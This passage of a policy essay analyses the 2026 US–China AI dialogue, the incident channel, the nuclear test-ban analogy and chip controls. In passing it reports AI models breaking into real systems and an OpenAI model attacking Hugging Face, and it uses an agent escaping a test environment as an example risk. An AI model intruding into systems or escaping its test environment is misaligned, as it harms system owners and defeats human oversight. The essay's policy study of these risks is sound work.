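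There were some signs of Chinese interest in talks. When Xi met Trump in South Korea in October 2025, China's account of the meeting listed AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for a return to official AI talks, and in February Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily described AI safety, like climate change, as a shared challenge.

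### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would talk about AI, but published almost nothing about the agreement. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese account, which foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave in answer to a question four days after the visit. He said the leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments. He didn't give a date, an agenda or the names of the officials who would take part.

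The American fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), doesn't mention AI. It covers a purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, Chinese imports of American farm goods worth at least $17 billion a year, and market access for beef and poultry. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the visit. The simplest explanation is that the leaders had agreed to talk but their officials hadn't yet decided what the talks would cover.

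Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. That would be a difficult subject for China, because many of its best models are open-weight. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly, calling for a "race to the top" on safety and saying the two countries should check their brakes before setting off.

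Chinese experts were more specific in several articles from the days around the summit, which Concordia AI summarises. These articles didn't represent official policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed narrow work on model evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, shared terminology and ways to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to exchange evaluation methods and incident reports as equals. Cai thought China would not accept being drawn into rules for assessing risk that the United States had written alone, and insisted that developing countries have a say in how the world governs AI.

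Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, by mid-July at the latest, but they began in late September, about 18 weeks after the summit. Asia Times cited a 21 July Reuters report that the governments were planning an AI dialogue, and predicted that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda when Xi visited Washington.

### The New York talks and the economic channel

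On 20 September, US and Chinese economic officials met in New York to prepare for Xi's visit. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that they discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. Bessent led the American team, and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations with the United States, led the Chinese one.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. The version the presidents accepted a few days later covers "incidents" without that condition. This could make it broader, but because the term is undefined, either government can decide for itself that an event doesn't count.

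China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The meeting took place during the mechanism's eighth round, alongside talks on tariffs and on new councils for trade and investment. Officials had already discussed AI in Geneva, outside this mechanism.

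The choice of channel affects who negotiates. Diplomats and national security officials led the Geneva talks, while the US treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier responsible for economic affairs led the talks in New York. The Geneva delegations met once, but the two New York leaders meet often and have direct access to their presidents, which helps explain how an idea discussed on a Sunday could become an agreed outcome by Friday.

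But Bessent and He also negotiate over tariffs, rare earths and purchases of American goods, which leaves them less time for AI. A trade dispute that suspended the consultations could also stop the AI talks, even if neither government objected to them. Either side could also withhold cooperation on AI to win concessions on trade.

Economic officials would need specialists to discuss how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The commerce ministry's account mentions no scientists, testing institutes or AI regulators. Some may have attended without being announced, but the American testing centre CAISI and the Chinese bodies that evaluate models have no announced role. It is also unclear which Chinese ministry will run the dialogue in the long term. The commerce ministry announced the New York talks, while the foreign ministry published the Washington outcome and answers questions about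 it.

### Two versions of the Washington outcome

The two governments issued separate documents at the end of Xi's visit. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China issued a list of eight outcomes, which Xinhua reproduced in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The seventh item on the Chinese list covers AI in three sentences.

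| | White House | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Agreement on the term "super intelligence" | Yes, by both leaders | Not mentioned |

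The two governments' descriptions of the dialogue are so similar that officials probably negotiated a common text and each government then used its own name for the technology. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both leaders had agreed to use that term. But the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, and Guo still called the talks an "AI" dialogue two days later.

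The difference may be just branding, since American officials now use "SI" for the whole technology, but it could matter in a dispute. Many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the model involved was only ordinary AI. A single definition of the models the channel covers would prevent this, whatever each side called them.

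The dates also differ slightly. Stan and Berkowitz both give the American deadline as "by November", which would have allowed an October meeting, while the Chinese list places the exchange in November. Both documents call it the "next" exchange, so the governments apparently counted the New York talks as the first.

Neither government's description of the dialogue mentions non-state actors, although Bessent had called keeping powerful models from them the aim of the talks in May. Intellectual property, which Asia Times expected to be high on the agenda, isn't on the Chinese list. According to Stan, the White House didn't explain what would count as an incident. The Chinese list has no definition either.

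The Chinese list also records an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. It lists this separately from the AI channel. If an AI system on a warship caused a collision, officers might use the military line, the AI channel or both, and the documents give no guidance on which to use.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make relations more durable. That is a fair reading of what the summit produced on AI, which was channels for discussion and very few decisions about the technology.

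The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". At a briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter asked Guo whether the narrow new mechanism reflected the American approach more than China's, and whether China was changing its position. Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), which gives the question and part of his answer. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) adds that he called talks with the United States an important way to spread AI's benefits and build stable relations.

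China can present its AI dialogue with the United States as part of a larger UN-centred system, while Washington wants it to remain between the two governments. This difference needn't prevent them from exchanging warnings, but it would become a problem if they agreed on a useful standard and China wanted to take it to the UN.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

At a New York dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent gave the fullest public account of what the dialogue might cover. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The United States expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

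These were American expectations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) states in its summary that the dialogue "will share testing methods", a stronger claim than Bessent made. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's September list contains neither subject. The incident channel has firmer support because both governments had announced it, though Bessent said in November that they were still setting it up.

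Xie Feng spoke at the same dinner. In Phoenix TV's Chinese-language report *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he calls for carrying out the leaders' agreements and expanding cooperation in trade, technology and culture, but does not mention model testing. The report attributes the plans for AI to Bessent and describes them as things the American side hopes to do with China. It contains much less about what Beijing wanted from the talks.

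China has some reason to welcome an exchange on testing. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory had already raised the idea of countries recognising each other's test results. But Zhou does not speak for the government, and testing before release is a sensitive subject for both sides. The United States would have to decide how much its companies and testers could reveal about unreleased models, and China's existing review before release is mainly about political content.

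Trump's position limits what Bessent can offer. In September, after agreeing to the incident channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because the United States needed to preserve its leadership in AI. Exchanging advice on testing fits that position, since each country can ignore the other's advice. A shared rule requiring models to pass a test before release would be much harder to reconcile with it.

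### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions of the understanding from the interview:

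- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version is far broader than the others. Some warships carry guns that can automatically detect and shoot down an incoming missile, because a sailor might react too slowly. Using one would probably break a rule that covers any military decision, but not a rule about launching major operations. American policy has also been more flexible than the first version. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The leaders more likely meant one of the two narrower versions.

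"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the leaders used in Lima. An officer who approves an AI system's list of 200 targets after a few seconds is involved in the decision, but may have no real chance to notice a mistake. But the Lima statement covers only nuclear weapons. If both governments accept the Shenzhen understanding, it would extend the principle to conventional forces, where militaries are more likely to use AI soon.

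It is hard to tell whether China accepts it in any of these forms. Both governments' accounts included the nuclear commitment in 2024 and the dialogue and incident channel in September. The Shenzhen understanding comes from an American treasury secretary's account of what the Chinese president had agreed to. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Without matching Chinese wording, the treasury secretary's account is good evidence of what the Trump administration believes it obtained, but weak evidence of what China's military must do.

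The "minimum guardrails" linked to the Shenzhen meeting are even less clear. AsiaOne similarly mentions "other safeguards" in the military understanding without listing them. They could be limits on particular weapons, rules for testing military software or a general promise to be careful. An agreement on any of these would matter, but an officer or a developer couldn't tell from the phrase alone what to do differently.

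In the same interview, Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions earlier that week. Bessent argued that competition had no bearing on a rule about military operations, which is plausible because neither country gains much from a war that software starts by mistake. The argument is weaker for exchanging test methods, which could help the other side build better models.

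### The November exchange and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes. Bessent had expected AI to be an important subject in Shenzhen, and the leaders evidently discussed its military use there. The governments could count that conversation as the promised exchange, since they had never specified who would attend or how long it would last. Officials could also have met without announcing it, or missed the deadline.

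If officials held a working meeting, they could have decided who answers the incident channel and what to report through it. If the presidents only spoke for a few minutes, they could have confirmed that they still supported the dialogue, but they could hardly have settled such details. If the two governments missed the deadline, that would be a poor start for a mechanism barely two months old, though their trade talks are often delayed too.

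Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. The announced business is mainly economic. AsiaOne mentions final approval of tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each country's goods and the future of the tariff truce, which the leaders extended by only two months in September. It doesn't mention AI plans for Miami, and Bessent described approaching the meeting from "a very realistic point of view".

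The leaders could still use it to announce progress on the channel or publish a common text on military AI. A wider G20 agreement is less likely because, Stan reports, the United States has asked the group not to govern AI. China would have to accept a bilateral result or wait for another forum.

### Scientists in the official record

Scientists had their clearest official role at the start, at the Bletchley summit. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and Britain used the summit to commission what became the International AI Safety Report.

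The published accounts of Geneva and Lima don't credit a particular study or institute. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already reached the same conclusion as the Lima statement, but neither president's account of the meeting mentions the dialogue. The AI sections of China's September list and the commerce ministry's account of the New York talks name no researchers either.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, published an essay on AI risk on the first day of the Beijing summit. The essay cited the International AI Safety Report as evidence that AI capabilities were advancing quickly and that managing the risks had become a global issue. Concordia AI reports that it also used Anthropic's Mythos model as an example and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other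 crises. This shows that an institution close to the state uses international safety research to argue for working with the United States, but not that the Chinese negotiators read the essay or the report.

Bessent's proposal to compare methods for testing models before release would be the most obvious way for scientists to join the talks. Treasury and commerce officials can agree on a telephone line themselves, but comparing test methods would require people who run evaluations. Neither government has publicly named anyone to do the comparison.

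## Does shared research make agreement more likely?

No official account of the US–China talks credits scientists with starting them. People who expect shared research to help can reply that its influence is slow and mostly out of sight. Their argument has four steps:

1. Scientists in both countries find the same danger, for example that an AI agent can break out of a test environment. Officials in Beijing and Washington then start from the same picture of the risk.
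2. To compare findings, the scientists settle on common terms and tests. They have to decide what counts as breaking out and how to measure it.
3. Governments use those terms and tests to write a limit that both can check. An inspector can test whether a model breaks out in more than one trial in a hundred, but not whether it is "safe and controllable".
4. Experts whom the leaders trust explain the danger and the proposed limit to them.

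Any of the steps can fail. Two laboratories might find the same danger but never agree on a test for it, or they might agree on a test that never comes to a minister's attention. The argument also doesn't explain why a government would want a limit in the first place. In nuclear arms control, research often shaped the terms of agreements between rivals but rarely determined when they were ready to agree.

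### Experts who agree across borders

The theory behind the argument comes from political science. Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal International Organization describes an "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Haas expected members, unlike a lobby, to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about cause and effect.

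Officials turn to such experts when they are uncertain, often only after a crisis has made them realize how little they understand. The experts explain what causes the problem and which policies might work. Some take up posts in ministries and international bodies, where their views become part of how those institutions routinely work, and officials they have persuaded in one country may persuade their counterparts in another. But Haas also argued that experts' influence depends heavily on the distribution of power between states, and that some leaders consult experts only to justify a decision they have already made.

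Adler (1992) applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The emergence of cooperation*. American specialists worked out the ideas behind arms control without a nuclear war to learn from. The American government adopted these ideas as its basis for negotiation, they spread to the Soviet Union, and the two countries built them into the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. AI safety researchers are also trying to prevent a catastrophe that nobody has observed.

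Adler's specialists came from one country, and the Soviet Union took up their ideas later. If AI follows the same pattern, one government has to adopt an idea and the other has to find it convincing, but the two countries don't need equal research output or many joint projects. An official in Beijing who took up a good foreign test could then matter more than another fifty Chinese papers. Expert ideas also need continuing political support. The United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences.

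*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) collects findings on when experts persuade governments. Experts are more persuasive when the issue is new or complex, when they can reach the top decision-makers, when respected quantitative data exist, and when their goals fit what institutions already want. Cross adds that a cohesive group is likely to have more influence than a divided one.

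AI safety is new and complex, but it meets the other conditions only in part. Several Chinese professors advise the state, but trade officials are running the talks. Researchers have plenty of data, yet two laboratories can get opposite results from the same test. Experts are also divided on loss of control. The Beijing red lines treat it as urgent, while CAICT has given it a lower priority. An official who wanted to do nothing could therefore find an expert to support that choice.

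### Twenty years of seismology

The ban on nuclear tests is a closer comparison, because scientists from rival countries worked together on how to check compliance. Underground explosions and earthquakes both send out waves that instruments in other countries can record. From the 1950s, governments and scientists argued over whether anyone could reliably tell the two apart.

Richards and Zavales write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most important technical issues in monitoring had all become apparent by 1963. That year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were hardest to detect from abroad. The Cuban Missile Crisis the year before had given the leaders a reason to agree, and the state of detection science helped determine which tests they could agree to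 ban.

Sweden proposed an expert group on verification to make some progress on the rest, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019). The Group of Scientific Experts, made up mostly of seismologists, worked from 1976 to 1996 under the Conference on Disarmament, where governments negotiate such treaties in Geneva. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* is an insider account by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. All three worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, and Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout.

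The group ran three worldwide trials of exchanging and processing seismic data, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When governments negotiated a complete ban between 1994 and 1996, they drew heavily on the results to design the monitoring system. Under the treaty, the monitoring body supplies data and each member state judges for itself whether someone has cheated, so rivals didn't have to accept a common judge.

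The case strongly supports the claim that common tests make a limit checkable, but gives much less support to the idea that research leads governments to negotiate. The seismologists had been at work for almost 18 years before negotiations began, and Ringdal and colleagues attribute the timing to a "window of political opportunity". The Cold War had ended, and the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in 1990. The group's work didn't create that opportunity, though the negotiators might well have run out of time without the work.

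Good science also didn't guarantee that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would enter into force. The Geneva negotiations ended in August 1996 without the unanimity the conference required, so the UN General Assembly adopted the text by vote the next month (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty still isn't in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and China and the United States have signed but not ratified it. The signatories comply with it anyway, according to the blog, and the monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. An AI agreement could likewise be useful without becoming binding law, if both countries found it in their interest to comply.

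AI researchers have a harder task than the seismologists had. An explosion sends a signal through the ground and across borders, but a company can train a dangerous model without producing anything that a foreign laboratory could record and interpret. New models can also make an AI test too easy within a year, whereas the physics of explosions stayed the same for twenty years. Finally, a good hacking test can help a developer train a model that is better at hacking, while exchanging earthquake records did not help anyone improve a bomb.

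The seismologists also had a mandate from governments and reported to the body that would negotiate the treaty, whereas no government is required to receive the results of the International Dialogues on AI Safety or the Singapore Consensus. Singapore could still play the role the Nordic countries did, because a small country can host rivals who wouldn't visit each other's laboratories. Sweden proposed the expert group, and in 1985 NORSAR hosted a workshop for the whole disarmament conference, with 84 participants from 41 countries.

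### Safety devices for a rival

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding examines when nuclear powers help rivals make their weapons safer. In one case, the United States described permissive action links, or warhead locks, to the Soviet Union. Ding argues that a country can share a simple safeguard by describing it, but that sharing a complex one requires continuing help from engineers, who have to explain it without revealing the weapon's design. He argues that this help depends on trust that scientists have already built. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused to share warhead-lock technology with China, partly because officials feared revealing too much about American weapons.

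If Ding is right, contact between AI scientists is worth keeping up even when it produces no agreement, because governments can't create that trust in the middle of a crisis. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the same history, but suggests that the United States may be safer avoiding technical cooperation and sticking to subjects such as risk management protocols and incident reporting. These two pieces of advice conflict somewhat, because experts who discuss only protocols may not learn to trust each other on anything complicated.

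The United States and China have tried this kind of cooperation before. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and security and was eager to learn, while the United States led in all three. Their weapons laboratories began exchanges in 1994, but these ended within a few years amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs.

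In 2016 the United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed their official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, but their contact hasn't yet revived official cooperation.

The comparison with nuclear safety devices is weakest for safeguards that, unlike a warhead lock, also make the product more useful, such as training on human feedback. Companies also own most of the relevant AI knowledge, so a president can't simply order engineers to explain it to a rival. But China's research has advanced enough that an American laboratory could learn from its work on agents or open-weight models, which makes an exchange easier to justify than one-way sharing.

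### More papers, no talks

Chinese researchers published about three times as many frontier safety papers in April 2026 as in an average month of 2024. Yet the US and Chinese governments held no official AI talks between May 2024 and September 2026, which suggests that more research is not enough to bring governments together.

The seismologists' experience shows that these two years don't rule out a slower effect. It is fairer to look at progress on each step of the argument, and the shared picture of risk has progressed the most. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) cites an American executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security, both from June 2026. In July, Xi Jinping devoted one of the four main parts of a speech in Shanghai to AI safety and called for AI to stay under human control. But by the end of that summer, several American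 models had broken into real systems, and officials could read about it in the news. Such incidents probably explain the growing concern at least as well as research papers do.

There is less evidence that shared research has given the two governments common terms. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua, suggests bringing shared science into the government dialogue by organising it around the three categories in the International AI Safety Report: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. But the governments haven't adopted these categories or said what counts as an "incident" for their new channel. They also haven't agreed on any test or limit for AI models.

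Xiao also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies, universities and specialist groups have most of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments have the power to make policy and manage a crisis.

Xiao considers the main obstacles to cooperation "less technical than political". That is probably true for now, since governments can exchange views or answer a phone call without a common test. But they would need one to draft a limit, and a lack of technical preparation could then delay a deal even if both leaders wanted it.

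### Why the talks restarted

China had shown interest in AI talks well before the Beijing summit, including in its account of the leaders' meeting in October 2025. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that Beijing had long wanted such talks. The main puzzle is therefore why Washington agreed to them in May 2026.

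Anthropic's Mythos model is the most plausible trigger. Tests of its hacking ability alarmed regulators and banks that spring. According to researchers at Fudan University, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said shortly before the summit that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model."

In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute credits the Mythos model with at least part of the momentum. Lee says Chinese officials first dismissed the model as American hype or an excuse to deny China access. They then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools for themselves while Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems remained exposed.

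This resembles the kind of shock that Haas described, and safety research contributed to it, because officials learned what Mythos could do from people who had tested it. But Mythos was an American model, and there is no sign that the alarm depended on Chinese papers or joint projects. The episode is evidence that evaluations can influence governments, but not that shared research did.

Both governments could publicly cite the fear of misuse by criminals and terrorists as a reason to talk. Fudan University's researchers note that this fear shifted attention from the rivalry between the two countries to a common threat, such as an attack on the global financial system, which a treasury secretary would naturally worry about. But the fear was not new in 2026, and the two governments left it out of their descriptions of the dialogue in September. It does more to explain how they justified the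 talks than why they started them.

Trade explains much of who talked and when. Paul Triolo writes in the DigiChina forum that the central purpose of the May summit was to reaffirm a truce over chip controls and rare earths. Trade teams had already been working on AI issues, and Bessent became the main American voice on them. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* gives an example of the administration's priorities. In December 2025, the administration paused plans to punish China for Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data, after officials warned that sanctions would hurt the trade deal.

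The two presidents also wanted their meetings to succeed. In May they adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability" to describe the relationship. An AI dialogue suited that phrase well because it committed neither president to much.

| Explanation | What it explains | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Washington's interest in spring 2026 and the focus on hacking | China's earlier interest |
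| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | A purpose both governments could defend | Why 2026, when the fear was old |
| Trade bargaining | The negotiators and the timetable | Why AI was among the subjects |
| The leaders' wish for stability | A promise to talk with few obligations | Why they didn't agree to it in October 2025 |
| Shared research | Ideas such as comparing tests and reporting incidents | The timing |

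Most likely, Mythos gave Washington a reason to talk, and the trade truce provided the meetings and the negotiators. Research may have contributed to the agenda afterwards. Scientists and Track 2 groups had already proposed comparing evaluations and reporting incidents, and both ideas came up in the autumn. But officials could have thought of an emergency line themselves, because Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963. They also had a new reason to want one after an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face in July.

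### Would Beijing negotiate in good faith?

McGuire doubts that shared research makes agreement more likely, mainly because of the 2024 talks in Geneva. By McGuire's account, the Americans sent leading technical experts to describe shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up.

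McGuire argues that the longer record supports the same conclusion. China has refused substantive arms control with the United States, and leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Chinese leaders also never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow took only nine months to sign their first agreements on a hotline and a test ban. McGuire considers the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons sensible, but not a model for agreements that would constrain China's AI development.

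The evidence from Geneva is relevant but limited. It covers one meeting, and McGuire worked on the chip controls that the Chinese delegation had come to complain about. Xiao replies that American behaviour is contradictory too, because Washington asks to discuss shared risks while treating China's AI industry as a strategic threat. But Xiao concedes that Beijing hasn't published an agenda or specific objectives for the dialogue, which has let the United States define much of it. If Beijing were eager for technical work, it would probably have said by now what work it wanted.

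McGuire's own plan is to tighten export controls until China is so far behind that it wants an agreement to restrain American AI. McGuire says that any agreement now would be impossible to verify, but expects a weaker China to comply because superior American models would help to catch it cheating. But a larger American lead would make China comply only if better models can detect violations, and if they can, verification is a technical problem that researchers can work on.

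The September agreement partly fits McGuire's prediction, since China accepted a dialogue and an incident channel but no limits on its models. But Trump was also reluctant to add guardrails, so the lack of limits is weak evidence of Chinese bad faith. China's choice of delegates for future meetings would be better evidence. If it sends people who run evaluations, and they bring results, McGuire's account of Geneva will look out of date. McGuire does support a narrow dialogue on safety, partly because it could build relationships for later. McGuire and Xiao disagree mainly about what the United States should do about chips in the meantime.

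### Reputation and leaks

A sceptic can distrust the scientists as well as the diplomats. Ronald Krebs, in a criticism of Haas that Cross reviews, suggests that experts may simply reflect their own country's culture and strategic interests. Chinese safety papers help China to look responsible and support its claim to a say in global rules. American companies gain from their safety research in much the same way.

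Motives matter little for results that others can reproduce, but much more for promises and for tests that a company keeps private. Anyone who doubts the Shanghai AI Laboratory's finding that Chinese models often ignored a safety reminder can download several of those models and repeat the test. An American negotiator can therefore use the published findings without treating the number of papers as evidence of what Beijing will accept.

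The risk that cooperation leaks capabilities is harder to address. RAND proposes choosing subjects with little technical content, and the two governments' incident channel fits that description. But this approach gives up much of the expected benefit of shared research, because common tests come from detailed technical work. The two governments could exchange incident reports for years and still measure their AI models' hacking ability in different ways.

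### Relative gains and slowing down

Cooperation that would benefit both sides can also fail if each fears the other will benefit more. Bessent has called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China, and said the lead is why China wants to discuss guardrails. Researchers at Fudan University also quote Bessent's plan to put American "best practices" and "values" into AI and spread them around the world. A Chinese official who reads this could reasonably suspect that a joint standard would favour American companies.

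Even defensive help can change the balance between the two countries. Triolo suggests extending to China the protection of AI tools that find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This would protect hospitals and power stations from criminals, but it would also remove some of the weaknesses that American spies use. Trump said after the May summit that the United States does to China what China does to it in cyberspace. The usual reply to worries about relative gains is to cooperate against dangers that threaten both countries, such as a terrorist with a new pathogen. That works best for biology, where neither government has much to lose if the other is better protected.

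Relative gains matter most when slowing down AI development. McGuire estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by about eight months. Suppose the two governments agreed to stop training stronger models for six months.

| What happens | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| Both countries stop | 8 months |
| China secretly continues and nobody notices | 2 months |
| The United States detects this after two months and resumes | 6 months |
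| The rule stops only models above a level that China hasn't reached | 2 months |

Chinese cheating would shrink the American lead by roughly the time it takes to detect it, up to the length of the pause. Research on verification could therefore do more for a slowdown than further proof that AI is dangerous. In the last row, the follower can catch up during the pause without cheating, because a limit at a fixed level of ability stops the leader first. These figures assume that Chinese companies keep advancing at the old American pace. They might go faster, because repeating a known result is usually easier than finding it.

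This objection is strong against a pause with poor verification but weak against an incident channel or a comparison of tests on open-weight models, because neither stops anyone from training models.

### Chip controls

American experts disagree about whether limits on chip exports help or hurt safety talks. McGuire thinks tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Anthropic also wants tighter controls, according to the online magazine Domino Theory. The company argues that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush out products with less testing, and both governments will be afraid to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it also has a commercial reason to favour the controls.

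Triolo answers that Anthropic hasn't explained how deeper safety cooperation could survive such a hostile policy. Sebastian Mallaby of CFR would go further and loosen the controls in exchange for a safety pact. Both approaches carry a risk. Under heavier pressure, China might devote all its effort to catching up rather than negotiate. If the United States sold the chips, it couldn't easily get them back if China broke the pact.

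Beijing hasn't simply asked for more chips, either. In January 2026 the United States began to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its most advanced. The conditions included giving the American government a share of the revenue and sending the chips through the United States for testing. By the May summit, American officials had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Researchers at Fudan University say the testing requirement raised fears of tampering and backdoors. Lee describes a dispute between Chinese officials who want computing power now and others who fear dependence on American suppliers.

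On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. In September, Xiao had asked both governments to avoid such steps just before a dialogue. The leaders still met for an hour and sounded upbeat (Michelle Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, The Straits Times, 2026). The tightening may have made the working-level AI exchange due that month more difficult, if officials held one. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the AI channel would have to continue without it.

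McGuire writes that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. Graylin heard a narrower complaint in Shanghai in July, that a lack of computing power also harms safety work.

That is plausible, but it wouldn't make Washington solely to blame. Evaluation normally needs far less computing power than training. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's hacking test, for example, takes 160 attempts per model. A company that can't spare enough computing power for this has put training and customers first, and might do the same with more chips. Beijing's hesitation over the H200 also weakens the complaint. Anthropic claims that fewer chips for China would make AI safer, while some people in China claim that more would. Neither side has measured whether laboratories did more or less testing after their chip supply changed.

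### Accusations of copying

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Companies often do it with their own models, but American developers accuse Chinese rivals of distilling American models without permission. Three leading American developers have reported such attacks, according to CSIS. In a memorandum before the May summit, the White House accused foreign actors, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models.

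The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came surprisingly close to the best American models. Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards. There is suspicion on the Chinese side too. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using it. Bessent and the commerce ministry had spent part of the summer trading threats, yet they were also central to the AI talks in September, where they were supposed to build trust.

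Efforts to stop copying can also get in the way of safety research. To evaluate a closed model, a laboratory sends it thousands of questions and stores the answers, and a company that wants to copy the model does much the same. An American developer that blocks suspicious Chinese users may therefore shut out a team testing for dangerous behaviour. American researchers don't face this problem with most Chinese models, because they can download the weights. If access to American models gets harder, Chinese scientists will have to take American test results on trust, while Americans can still check many Chinese results.

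## What narrow agreements would require

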